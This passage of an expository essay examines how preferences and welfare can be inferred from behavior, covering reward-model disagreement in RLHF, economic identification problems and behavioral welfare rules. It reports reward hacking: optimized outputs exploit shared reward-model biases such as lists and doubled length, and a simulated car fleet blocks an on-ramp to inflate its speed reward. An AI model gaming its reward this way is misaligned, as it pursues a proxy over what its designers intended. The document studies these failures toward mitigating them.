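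On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were nearly equally accurate. The largest ones correctly predicted people's preferences between Reddit summaries an average of 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On the assistant task, their average accuracy was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

On both the Reddit and assistant tasks, and at every model size, two reward models from different initial training runs ranked different outputs best out of 16 more than half the time. Each model also scored its own top-ranked outputs much higher than models from other runs did, and this gap persisted in larger models. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the reward models' rankings of new outputs agreed less and less, especially when the penalty for departing from the original behavior was weak.

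Different favorites are not necessarily bad ones, as the concert example showed. To check the quality of the results, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge. In some reinforcement learning runs, the judge's scores fell while the optimized scores rose. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, detected more of these declines than the judge did. This suggests that the judge made some of the same mistakes as the smaller models, so its scores understated the problem.

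### Does averaging several reward models help?

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which were groups of five reward models. On the Reddit task, they measured how often the judge preferred an output chosen by the largest reward models to one from the unoptimized language model. Outputs chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their initial training and 90% for ensembles whose members had separate initial training.

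Even the more diverse ensembles shared some mistakes, and optimization made the results of these mistakes more common. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such habits:

- The assistant put about half its answers in the form of a list. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this form, and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
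- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original posts.
- The summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Afrin and Shihab explain why averaging has limited effect. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Five models with independent errors reduce the variance to 20% of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance only to 60%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50%.

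Comparing the models' scores with one another can't reveal the shared error either. If we add some amount to the true quality of an output and subtract the same amount from every model's error, all the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between them. Similarly, with the reversed planner and reward function, two changes canceled in everything the observer could see. Here, an independent check of the outputs can reveal the shared error.

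Afrin and Shihab made such a check using school mathematics problems with known answers. Averaging five judges raised the proportion of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Selecting by the five-judge average gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among their 32 candidates. The small language model that wrote the candidates was right only 3% of the time, so the test may not represent stronger models.

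Using more varied evaluators has not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged evaluations from Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, one of which was also the model being trained. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but the same collapse still occurred late in the run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding more reward models of the same kind brings the result closer to that of optimizing their average score, so any bias in that average remains.

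### How well does accuracy predict the result?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured each language model's improvement with a separate reward model, which stood in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings negative. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless when calculating accuracy usually made it a better predictor of improvement, but still a weak one.

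This is partly because errors in a reward model can sometimes lead to a better result. In one of their simulations, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre output was initially more common than the best one, training with the correct rewards moved toward the mediocre one and stalled there. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre output −1 sent training straight to the best output.

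*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates the effect of where the errors fall. It uses an automatic checker that accepts the correct answer to each question and a few wrong ones. The experiments keep the checker's error rate fixed and vary how many questions share the same wrong answers. Before training, a small language model gives the correct answer 44% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 13% of the time. When few questions share a wrong answer, training tends to suppress it. This effect weakens as more questions share the answer, and eventually disappears. Training with two checkers that have the same error rate can therefore lead to different behavior.

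Unequal reward models can also produce nearly equal results. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports on eight that were closely matched to the language model in training. Their scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but after reinforcement learning the language models averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest test score produced the best result. An average over many tasks could hide changes in style like the assistant's lists, but these figures count against the idea that any difference between reward models grows large under optimization.

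### From reward models to one person's values

The reward models in these experiments agree in a much weaker sense than the two interpretations of the coffee drinker do. Reward models that are right about 71% of comparisons may be wrong about different ones, as Brown and Jones were about Ella. Even if they agreed on every comparison in the data, the data would still be a finite sample. Developers could retrain the reward models on people's judgments of the long summaries and the lists, whereas no such data would distinguish the willing coffee drinker from the reluctant one.

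The preference data also comes from many people, whose tastes may differ, so a reward model that favors detailed summaries and one that favors short ones may each be right about some of the raters. The experiments show that reward models equally accurate on familiar examples can produce different results after optimization. They don't test what would happen to one person if an optimizer acted on each of two complete interpretations of everything she does.

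## What happens when economists choose policies using equivalent models of choice?

Economists advise governments on which taxes, subsidies and public programs would make people better off. They usually fit a model to people's past choices. They can then use the model to predict what people would do under a new policy and to judge whether those people would gain. Models that fit past choices equally well may give different predictions of behavior, different estimates of the gain, or both.

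Suppose a woman pays $40 for a warranty on a $200 phone that has a 5% chance of breaking. The warranty pays out $10 on average, so she loses an average of $30 by buying it. A standard economic model, in which people act rationally on correct beliefs, can explain her choice by assuming she is very averse to risk. A model of bounded rationality, which allows for reasoning errors, can explain it by assuming she thinks the phone has a 25% chance of breaking. Both models predict the purchase. If a regulator banned the warranty, the standard model implies that she would lose protection she values, while the other implies that she would save $30 on average.

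Economists who propose models of bounded rationality often hear that a standard model could explain the same behavior. Spiegler's *But Can't we Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?* examines this objection using a model of a market with boundedly rational consumers. He finds that standard explanations tend to bring "extra baggage" and thinks economists should demand more evidence for them.

The warranty buyer shows how an explanation of one choice can have consequences for others. A common model of risk assumes that people's caution doesn't depend on how rich they are. Under that model, anyone cautious enough to buy this warranty would refuse a coin toss that loses $60 on tails, however much it pays on heads. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet, so the mistaken belief seems a more likely explanation. But this argument works only because the standard explanation has such consequences.

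Sometimes the competing models are harder to tell apart. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) presents a model of people whose preferences stay the same but who find temptation unpleasant. In finite settings, it can reproduce all the behavior of models in which people's preferences change over time, like those of the gym member who went home. But the two kinds of model have different implications for welfare. If a person's only problem is that her preferences change, removing candy helps her only when she would have eaten it, whereas if resisting candy is unpleasant, removing it helps even on days when she would have resisted.

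### What a choice reveals about welfare

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that an economist can never tell from choices alone which situation is better for a person, even if she is perfectly rational and he can observe as many of her choices as he likes.

Let h(x|X) be a person's happiness when she chooses x from a set of options X. If she takes candy from a bowl of candy and apples, we learn that candy makes her happier than an apple would when both are in the bowl. We do not learn whether she would be happier with a bowl that had only apples. An economist could add 100 to her happiness from everything in the mixed bowl, and the model would still predict that she takes the candy. By adding enough to her happiness from every option in any one set, he could make that set the best for her in the model.

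Letting her choose between the bowls may not show which one would make her happier, because she may also have feelings about making that choice. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who would enjoy life on a health farm without temptations but would feel miserable about having decided to go there. She never books a stay, so she behaves exactly like someone who is happy with candy in the house.

The same problem arises in well-known experiments where people divide money between themselves and a stranger. Most would rather have $11 while the stranger gets $25 than have $10 each. This could mean that they don't mind having less than others, or that they mind it a good deal but mind even more being the person who takes $15 from a stranger. People of the second kind would be happier if someone else imposed the equal split. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that surveys do find people less satisfied when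 their neighbors are better off.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that an option is equally good for a person whatever else she could have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often reasonable. Their own most extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happier if death were unavoidable, and they use common sense to reject it. But they argue that the assumption comes from outside the choice data, which makes it a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

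With suitable assumptions, economists can infer both a person's preferences and her mistakes from her choices. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who bets on coin tosses, and assume that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, so she gives up $5 to have the larger prize on tails. After three tails, she gives up $5 to have the larger prize on heads. When she has seen no tosses, she does neither. She apparently believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

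She then bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she thinks tails is due, she must like oranges more than apples and be giving up a piece of fruit for what she believes is a better chance of getting them. Her chance is the same with either bet, so a helper who knew about the fallacy would choose the bet with more fruit for her.

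An economist could explain all of these bets without assuming that she made a mistake by letting the value of the prizes depend on the coin, just as value depended on rain in one interpretation of the window cleaner. He would also conclude that she prefers oranges, but he would not change her bet.

### Subsidies for firms

Economists can disagree about a new policy even if they all assume people are rational. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) study models in which a person or firm repeatedly picks one of several actions, and each choice affects the situation, or state, they face next. If there are A actions and X states, the model has A × X payoffs, but the data provide only (A − 1) × X independent choice probabilities. That leaves X payoffs free to vary.

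Suppose a firm decides each year whether to operate. It can be in six states, depending on whether it operated last year and whether demand is high, medium or low. With two actions, there are twelve payoffs to infer but only six observed probabilities, one for each state. Economists usually resolve this by setting some payoffs to zero, often with little evidence for doing so.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues call a prediction identified when every payoff function that fits the data leads to the same prediction, which is the invariance test applied to policies. All the fitting models predict the same behavior if a policy adds an amount known in advance to a payoff, or removes an action and leaves everything else unchanged. Their predictions generally differ if the policy changes one action's payoff by a percentage, or changes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Further assumptions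 about the form of the payoffs can make the predictions match in some of these cases, provided that the assumptions are true.

They illustrate this with a simulated firm that pays 9 to enter a market, pays a fixed cost of 5.5 a year while it operates, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. They then fit two incorrect models to its behavior, one that sets the scrap value to zero and one that sets the fixed cost to zero. Both reproduce the behavior exactly. The table shows what each predicts for a firm outside the market, at medium demand, if the government pays 10% of the entry cost.

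| Model | Entry cost | Chance of entering before the subsidy | Chance of entering with it | Firm's long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 9 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 5.4 |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 87.5% | 87.3% | −0.3 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 87.5% | 99.8% | 88.8 |

If a model assumes that firms get nothing when they leave, entering is less attractive, so the entry cost must be low to explain why firms enter so often. The cost comes out negative, and the subsidy becomes a tax. In the model without fixed costs, operating looks very profitable, so the entry cost must be huge to explain why firms ever stay out.

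A flat subsidy of 0.9 gives the same results as the true model in all three cases. It is the same policy as the percentage subsidy, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. An economist who knew the amount in advance could use any of the models, but one who knew only the percentage would need the right entry cost.

### Agreeing about behavior but not about welfare

In the firm example, the models predict the same behavior and welfare under the flat subsidy, but their predictions of both differ under the percentage subsidy. Behavior and welfare don't always go together this way, however. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that predicting the same behavior is necessary but not sufficient for predicting the same welfare.

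Suppose a firm's choices show that staying open is worth 2 more to it than closing. Those choices fit a model in which staying open is worth 5 and closing is worth 3, and also a model in which they are worth −1 and −3. If a change in the economy doubles every payoff, staying open becomes worth 4 more than closing in both models, so they still make the same prediction. But if the firm stays open, the change raises its payoff from 5 to 10 in the first model and lowers it from −1 to −2 in the second.

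Watching what firms do after the change would not show which judgment about welfare is right, because choices depend on the differences between payoffs, while the gain from a policy may also depend on the level of the payoffs.

### Crops, fallow land and fertilizer

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also compare two models of American farmland, using land-use records from 2008 to 2013. Each year a field's owner decides whether to plant crops. The cost of planting may depend on how long the field has been out of crops. Unfarmed land becomes rougher, but a year's rest can also restore the soil.

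The simpler model assumes that leaving a field out of crops costs nothing, apart from returns that the researchers could measure. The other model replaces this assumption with data on the prices at which owners sold fields, which it treats as the land's value to its owner. It estimates that planting crops costs an average of $1,229 an acre if the field was already in crops, and $1,119 after a year's rest. The simpler model's estimates are $722 and $2,584, so a year's rest appears to make planting much more expensive.

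Both models predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. If returns rose permanently by 10%, farmers would eventually plant between 5% and 6% more land. The predictions match because the data determine how returns affect farmers' choices, and the models differ only in the other costs.

To imitate a fertilizer tax, Kalouptsidi and colleagues then raised the cost of replanting a field by a tenth of the benefit of giving it a year's rest. The model that used land prices predicted 16% less cropland, while the simpler model predicted 32% more because its estimates showed no benefit from resting the land, so the tax acted as a subsidy in that model.

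The farmland study compares predictions of behavior and does not calculate who would gain. But when models that fit the data predict different behavior, they cannot all imply the same effects on welfare. Land prices gave the researchers grounds to reject the simpler model, but only with an added assumption about how the land market works.

### A mistake or a moment's fancy

People seldom choose as consistently as these models predict. A household that usually prefers restoring streams to restoring forests will sometimes choose the forests at the same price. Economists often model this by adding a random amount to each option's value on each occasion.

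Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, shows that this random amount has two interpretations, and that people's choices can't reveal which is right. It may be a passing taste, which he calls a "moment's fancy", or it may be the size of the household's mistake in choosing. Suppose the streams are normally worth $40 to a household and the forests $30. If the household chooses the forests because its taste has briefly changed, it gets what it wants at that moment, but if it chooses them by mistake, it loses $10.

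Banzhaf's own method looks for stable values that explain the choices with as little of this random amount as possible. He requires only that people prefer more of a good thing to less and that their preferences meet some mild regularity conditions. Many sets of values may then fit, so the method usually gives a range instead of a single figure.

He applied it to a survey of households in the Southern Appalachian Mountains, where acid rain has damaged the streams and forests. He found that the average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements. A mixed logit, a standard model that makes stronger assumptions about the random amounts and the form of people's values, gave $49. If the program cost each household $100, it would not be worth the cost according to the standard model, but the range is too wide to show whether it would be. At $30, the program would be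 worth the cost at every value in the range.

In this survey, the uncertainty about the program's value comes mostly from having only a few choices per household, which leave many possible values for the streams and forests, rather than from mistakes or passing tastes. Banzhaf could explain 97% of the choices without any random amount, and the average random amount was about 75 cents, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit. So the mixed logit, the standard model, contains far more behavior that someone could interpret as either a mistake or a passing taste.

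### Relying only on unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare without deciding which choices are mistakes. Under their rule, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the rule doesn't rank them.

They do not claim that this uncovers a person's real objectives. They think her choices should guide policy because they are hers, without any need to show that they reflect something deeper. Bernheim traces this way of defining welfare to the beginnings of revealed preference theory, which infers what people prefer from what they choose.

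The rule never ranks any option above one that a person chose from the same set, as long as her choice counts as evidence. It also can't lead a planner from x to a better y, then to a still better z, and back to x, provided the planner knows what the person would choose from every small set of options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never overrules her choices settles fewer comparisons.

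Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude some choices from the evidence, such as those people make when a seller has confused them. But they acknowledge that analysts can't always tell from choices alone which ones to exclude. Suppose a woman plans on Sunday to skip dessert on Monday, then eats it. One economist may trust the plan because temptation wasn't affecting her yet, while another may trust the later choice because only then could she properly appreciate the dessert. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to keep both choices and accept that the two conflict.

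Rubinstein and Salant (2009), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, object that the rule settles too little, and that it settles less as more choices are observed, because each one can create a new conflict. They would instead make an assumption about why a person's choices vary and use it to infer her preferences from them.

One of their examples, with cakes in place of letters, concerns a woman who reads a menu in alphabetical order. When the café has both apple cake and cheesecake, she orders cheesecake on Mondays and apple cake on Fridays. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank the two cakes. But suppose she stops at the first item that is good enough for her that day, and orders the best available if nothing is. On Mondays she reads past the apple cake, so it isn't good enough, and the cheesecake must be better. On Fridays her standards are lower, and she stops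 before she reaches the cheesecake. She therefore prefers cheesecake, even though she orders apple cake on Fridays when both are available.

The two approaches can also give opposite answers. Suppose a man ranks four cities for a holiday on two occasions.

- In spring, his order is Cairo, Berlin, Athens, Dublin.
- In autumn, his order is Dublin, Berlin, Athens, Cairo.

He puts Berlin above Athens both times, so Berlin is better for him by Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Rubinstein and Salant consider a man who sometimes reverses two cities by mistake and, when he does, also reverses everything between them. Suppose his real order were the one he gave in spring, where Berlin is between Cairo and Athens. When he put Athens above Cairo in autumn, he should also have put Athens above Berlin, but he didn't. Only two real orders are consistent with both of his rankings, and both put Athens above Berlin: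 (1) Cairo, Athens, Berlin, Dublin and (2) Dublin, Athens, Berlin, Cairo.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about his mistakes. The data can rule out some assumptions. For example, he can't merely be confusing cities that are next to each other in his real order, because Cairo changes places with all three others, and a city can be next to at most two in any order. But several assumptions may fit the data, and choosing among them means deciding which of his answers were errors.

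*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes the whole project of inferring the preferences people would have had if they had reasoned correctly. It argues that this project treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. But the woman in the café may have no settled ranking of cakes for her habits to distort.

### How much do inconsistent choices leave open?

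Rubinstein and Salant's worry that the rule of unambiguous choice would leave too much undecided is partly an empirical question. Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the rule to two datasets, expecting it to be imprecise. For each set of options a person had chosen from, they counted how many the rule left as possibly best for her, and the rule gave a definite answer if only one remained.

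In an experiment, 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in installments. They faced every menu of two, three or four plans from each of two groups of four. Just over half of them made inconsistent choices. For those students, the rule narrowed the menus from an average of about 2.5 plans to 1.32.

The other data recorded ten years of grocery shopping by 1,190 Americans who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin combined each month's food into a bundle of six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food. They compared each month's bundle with those the same person bought in other months and could have afforded that month. Every shopper was inconsistent at some point, yet the rule left an average of only 1.33 bundles.

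The rule worked less well for some people. For 9% of the inconsistent students, it ranked half of the pairs of plans or fewer. For 21% of the shoppers, its rankings did go in circles, because nobody had observed their choices from every possible set of bundles. Even so, the results are good evidence that inconsistent choices can still be a useful guide to familiar options.

The rule may also give a definite answer that is wrong. The coffee drinker who takes a cup whenever she can chooses unambiguously, so the rule ranks coffee as better for her whether she drinks it willingly or reluctantly. If she also signs up for a course on quitting, the rule no longer gives an answer.

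### Options nobody has chosen before

Bouacida and Martin tested the rule on sets of options that people had already faced, not on a payment plan or a diet that was new to them. When a person has never had the chance to choose an option, the rule needs a prediction of what she would do.

Even when every option is familiar, a new combination can leave a planner unsure which is best. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who, when offered two options at a time, chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each option loses to another, so these choices do not show which is best when all three are available. If we learn that she would choose a from the three, the cycle is broken, because she does not always choose c over a. Until then, a planner has to rely on a model to predict her choice.

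Models that fit a person's past choices equally well may make different predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the models will agree about a new action only under restrictive conditions. Roughly, the new action's payoff must be a weighted average of the payoffs of existing actions, plus or minus a known amount, and its probabilities of leading to each later state must be averages of theirs with the same weights. For example, a contract under which a coin toss decides each year whether a field is planted with crops would meet these conditions.

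Two models that both explain why a farmer plants crops can predict different responses to an offer to rent his field for solar panels, even if everyone knows exactly what the rent is worth. Suppose that in one model, planting crops is worth 5 to the farmer and leaving the field as pasture is worth 3. In the other, they are worth −1 and −3. He plants crops under both models, but if the rent is worth 2, he turns it down under the first and accepts it under the second.

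## Can more evidence or stricter rules of interpretation remove the disagreement?

Economists could find out which model of the farmer is better by offering him the rent and seeing whether he accepts. Many disagreements between interpretations can end this way, because the interpretations agree only about what a person has done so far, or about what she would do in one environment. Disagreements are harder to resolve when the interpretations agree about everything she would do in any environment.

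### Watching the person in new environments

Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter who could set up any environment would learn a person's rewards. Suppose a woman could spend her morning in eight ways. The first experiment sorts them into pairs and lets her choose one from each pair. The four she chooses go on to the next round, so three experiments find her favorite morning, and three more find her least favorite.

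The experimenter then compares each of the other six mornings with a gamble between those two. If the person prefers tea to an even chance of the best or the worst, tea belongs in the upper half of the scale, and the next gamble has a three-in-four chance of the best. Each experiment halves the remaining range for all six mornings at once, so seven experiments measure every score to within a hundredth of the scale. That makes thirteen experiments in total, and 27 would be enough for a thousand mornings.

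If a person in a maze always walks past spot A to reach spot B, her route doesn't show whether she likes A. An experimenter with less power can still move the walls to find out how much farther away B must be than A before the person settles for A.

All of this assumes that she picks the option she values most. If her planner always picked the lowest-scoring option, the same thirteen experiments would lead us to mistake her least favorite morning for her favorite. A tea morning with a true score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would get an inferred score of 0.7. None of the results would look odd, because the reversed interpretation predicts them all.

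To use the experiment on the window cleaner, the observer has to know how she responds to forecasts. Suppose a weather service announces that the chance of rain is one half. If she adopts that figure, the two interpretations disagree. On the even-odds interpretation, she doesn't care whether a payment comes in rain or in dry weather, while on the rainy-day interpretation she prefers a payment in rain to any dry-weather payment less than four times as large. If she instead treats the announcement as further evidence and combines it with what she already thought, it multiplies her odds of rain by the same factor under both interpretations, so they still agree about every bet.

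New environments are most useful for telling means from ends. If the traveler learns that there will be no more holidays and still wants to pack, she probably likes packing. If she no longer wants to, she was packing for the sake of the trip.

### Showing people what an optimizer would do

Nobody can try every environment, so it makes sense to concentrate on the situations an optimizer would bring about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that does this. In one of its tasks, a designer rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. The fleet learns to block an on-ramp, which keeps other cars from joining the highway and slowing traffic. The method collects feedback on whether this outcome is better than one from a simpler policy that imitates human drivers, and uses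 that feedback to learn a correction to the reward function. It then optimizes the corrected function and collects feedback on the new outcome.

When the original reward function ranks two outcomes wrongly, a correction could raise the score of the better one or lower the score of the worse one. The method favors lowering, on the assumption that designers mostly err by scoring outcomes too high, and relaxes this assumption as comparisons accumulate. The other tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes in a simple grid. On all four tasks, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, which included learning a reward function from scratch. Optimizing the repaired function further did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made the results worse in the insulin task.

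Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got the comparisons in these experiments from a simulated person they had programmed to be Boltzmann-rational about the true reward function, so the planner was known. With a real person, this feedback could still expose the mistake about the traveler, who would reject endless packing. But if the reluctant coffee drinker compared a month with coffee to a month without it and chose coffee, the method would record that she preferred coffee, although she might have chosen it only because of a craving. So this feedback can separate interpretations that agree only about familiar situations, but not those that also agree about which proposals she would accept.

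### Asking the person

What the coffee drinker says about coffee is also behavior, and both interpretations can explain it. An observer who wants to learn from it needs an assumption about when people's words reveal their values. One assumption is that people mean what they say when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. Under this assumption, if she says in the afternoon that she would like to stop, the observer gives her words more weight than the cup she drinks at seven the next morning. Another assumption is that actions reveal people's values better than words do. That seems wrong for many people who are trying to quit something, but right for the man who says he cares about the poor and gives them almost nothing.

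Even a sincere request may not reveal what someone wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) points out that people ask for what they believe a machine can do. In its example, a user's request about a bill doesn't mention that the user wants to schedule a credit card payment for a later date. The paper proposes giving a language model the user's plan along with the request and letting it ask unlimited questions. A second language model plays the user, with extra information about the user's goals and beliefs. Because the researchers chose the user's goal, they can check the answers against it, which nobody can do for the coffee drinker.

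A helper can also ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether language models can tell when someone's preferences are too unsettled to act on. Of the model Astra's 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude's 551. Both models usually recognized the cases that needed a question or a change of plan, but they often failed to act when they already knew enough.

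People's judgments of their own values are not fixed either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers. To use testimony, an observer has to decide which order, if any, reveals what the person really values.

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so these judgments can't come from watching behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

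This agreement is useful to a helper because the coffee drinker relies on the same assumptions when she talks. She tells a friend "I'm trying to cut down" because she knows how the friend will take it. A helper that followed different rules would misunderstand her by her own standards. But the agreement doesn't prove the assumptions are true. People who share an assumption will reach the same conclusions whether it is right or wrong, much as reward models with the same bias can all give a bad answer a high score.

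### Charity, humanity and naturalness

Philosophers have proposed rules that would exclude some interpretations even when they fit all the behavior. Davidson's principle of **charity** requires an interpreter to treat people as mostly right in their beliefs and mostly rational. The principle of **humanity**, which Richard Grandy proposed in 1973, requires the interpreter to treat them as being as much like us as possible, including in their mistakes. David Lewis added a preference for **naturalness**. He held that, other things being equal, people's thoughts are about properties that mark real similarities, such as being green, rather than contrived ones, such as being green until 2050 and blue afterward.

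| Rule | Coffee drinker with reversed values | Window cleaner | Traveler who packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Rules out someone who always chooses what she values least, and counts against a reluctant drinker | Favors the interpretation in which she knows the true chance of rain | Counts against a love of packing, because she stops packing to go on holiday |
| Humanity | Rules out someone who always chooses what she values least, but allows a reluctant drinker | Allows both interpretations | Makes a love of packing unlikely |
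| Naturalness | Little help | Little help | Little help |

The naturalness rule helps least because the rival interpretations concern the same ordinary things. Avoiding coffee is as natural a goal as drinking it, and both accounts of the window cleaner are about rain and money. The rule is more useful against a reward function that gives 1 to whatever a person does, because the actions it rewards, such as drinking coffee when well and going without it when ill, have nothing in common except that the person does them.

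Charity removes the most disagreement, but it can mistake a false belief for an unusual value. It would lead to the right interpretation of the window cleaner if she knew that the chance of rain was 0.2. If she didn't, it would lead to the same interpretation, and her mistake would be read as a special need for money on rainy days. If the woman who bought the phone warranty put the chance of a breakage at 25%, an interpreter who gave her the true figure of 5% and kept her bets the same would have to draw the strange conclusion that money is worth about six times as much to her when her phone is broken.

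Charity can also support conflicting interpretations. A charitable interpreter of the coffee drinker's actions will conclude that she likes her coffee. But if she says she wants to stop, a charitable interpreter of her words will believe her and conclude that she acts against her own values when she drinks it. To choose between these interpretations, the rule must specify whether irrational behavior or a mistaken belief about oneself is the worse fault.

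The principle of humanity handles this more sensibly, because most of us know what it is like to have a bad habit. Under it, the interpreter asks ordinary questions, such as whether the woman has tried to quit before, or whether the window cleaner ever reads a forecast. The answers can make one interpretation much more likely, but they are less useful for estimating numbers. An optimizer should pay the window cleaner when it rains if she thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and when it is dry if she thinks the chance is 35%, and either belief would be an ordinary one to hold.

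The rule also depends on who "we" are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. The rule also works against unusual people. Someone who really enjoyed packing more than traveling would have trouble convincing an interpreter who followed the rule of this.

Lewis was convinced that two radically different interpretations cannot both meet all the rules. If he was right, some further rule separates the willing drinker from the reluctant one and is worth looking for, but an optimizer can't follow it until somebody finds it. His conviction also concerns only interpretations that meet every rule perfectly. When a woman's words conflict with her habits, every interpretation breaks some rule, and two of them may break different rules to about the same degree.

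### Looking inside the brain

People's brains differ in how they produce behavior, so there is more to look for than behavior itself, though a follower of Quine might deny this. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with two short programs for Alice, the poker player. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in the example hand, but anyone who reads them can see that Alice is trying to win in the first and to lose in the second.

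This kind of evidence could distinguish between interpretations that agree about all behavior, which no experiment on behavior can do. It works for Alice because the programs contain labels such as "chance of winning". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the labels help only if they mean what they seem to mean, and that a brain has no labels. A scientist who finds a signal that rises whenever the coffee drinker sees a cup has to decide whether it represents value or craving. The obvious test is whether the signal matches what the coffee drinker chooses or what she says she wants, but the scientist then has to decide again whether to trust her choices or her statements.

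The same goes for the minus signs in the reversed interpretation. A brain might contain a quantity that falls when things go well, and a mechanism that acts to reduce it. We could describe this quantity as a value that the brain minimizes or as a cost that it minimizes, and only the second description makes sense of the person. Evidence from the brain seems more likely to help with the window cleaner. If her brain held an estimate of the chance of rain that also guided choices not involving money, such as whether to carry an umbrella, we could reasonably treat that estimate as her belief.

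### Common sense from human text

Language models may be an easier source of normative assumptions, since they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain themselves and each other. *From Weights to Words* (2026) argues that separating preferences from choices requires strong assumptions about psychology, because any two options differ in countless ways, only a few of which matter to the person choosing. It finds that language models pick up such assumptions in training and reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in words.

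Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, compared these explanations with people's. They used an earlier psychology experiment with 47 choices between bags of candy. In one, someone takes a single candy over a bag with two others. Participants had ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. The correlation was 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks.

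The model had also acquired the human mistake of assuming that people choose more rationally than they do. Both rankings were close to what a calculation would give if the people choosing were almost perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues tested how rational people are on a set of nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with picking the gamble that paid more on average, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, the model gave answers closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people had been.

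An interpreter who overestimates people's rationality will tend to mistake their errors for preferences, as an economist might with the warranty buyer. Newer language models may predict gambles better than these older ones, but more accurate predictions of people's choices would not by themselves show which choices were mistakes.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) tested more directly whether language models can recognize mistakes. In one example, the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Given a biased and an unbiased answer to questions like this, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased one 98% of the time. A much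 smaller model, Mistral-7B, scored 82% on a larger set covering 29 biases.

Horter and colleagues used these judgments to adjust β, the measure of how reliably a person picks the better option, separately for each comparison. If a choice looks biased, its β falls toward 0 and the reward model learns little from it. They tested this on simulated data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A language model trained in the usual way gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time, while one trained with the adjustment gave it 67.6% of the time. The gain was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized best, but at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing.

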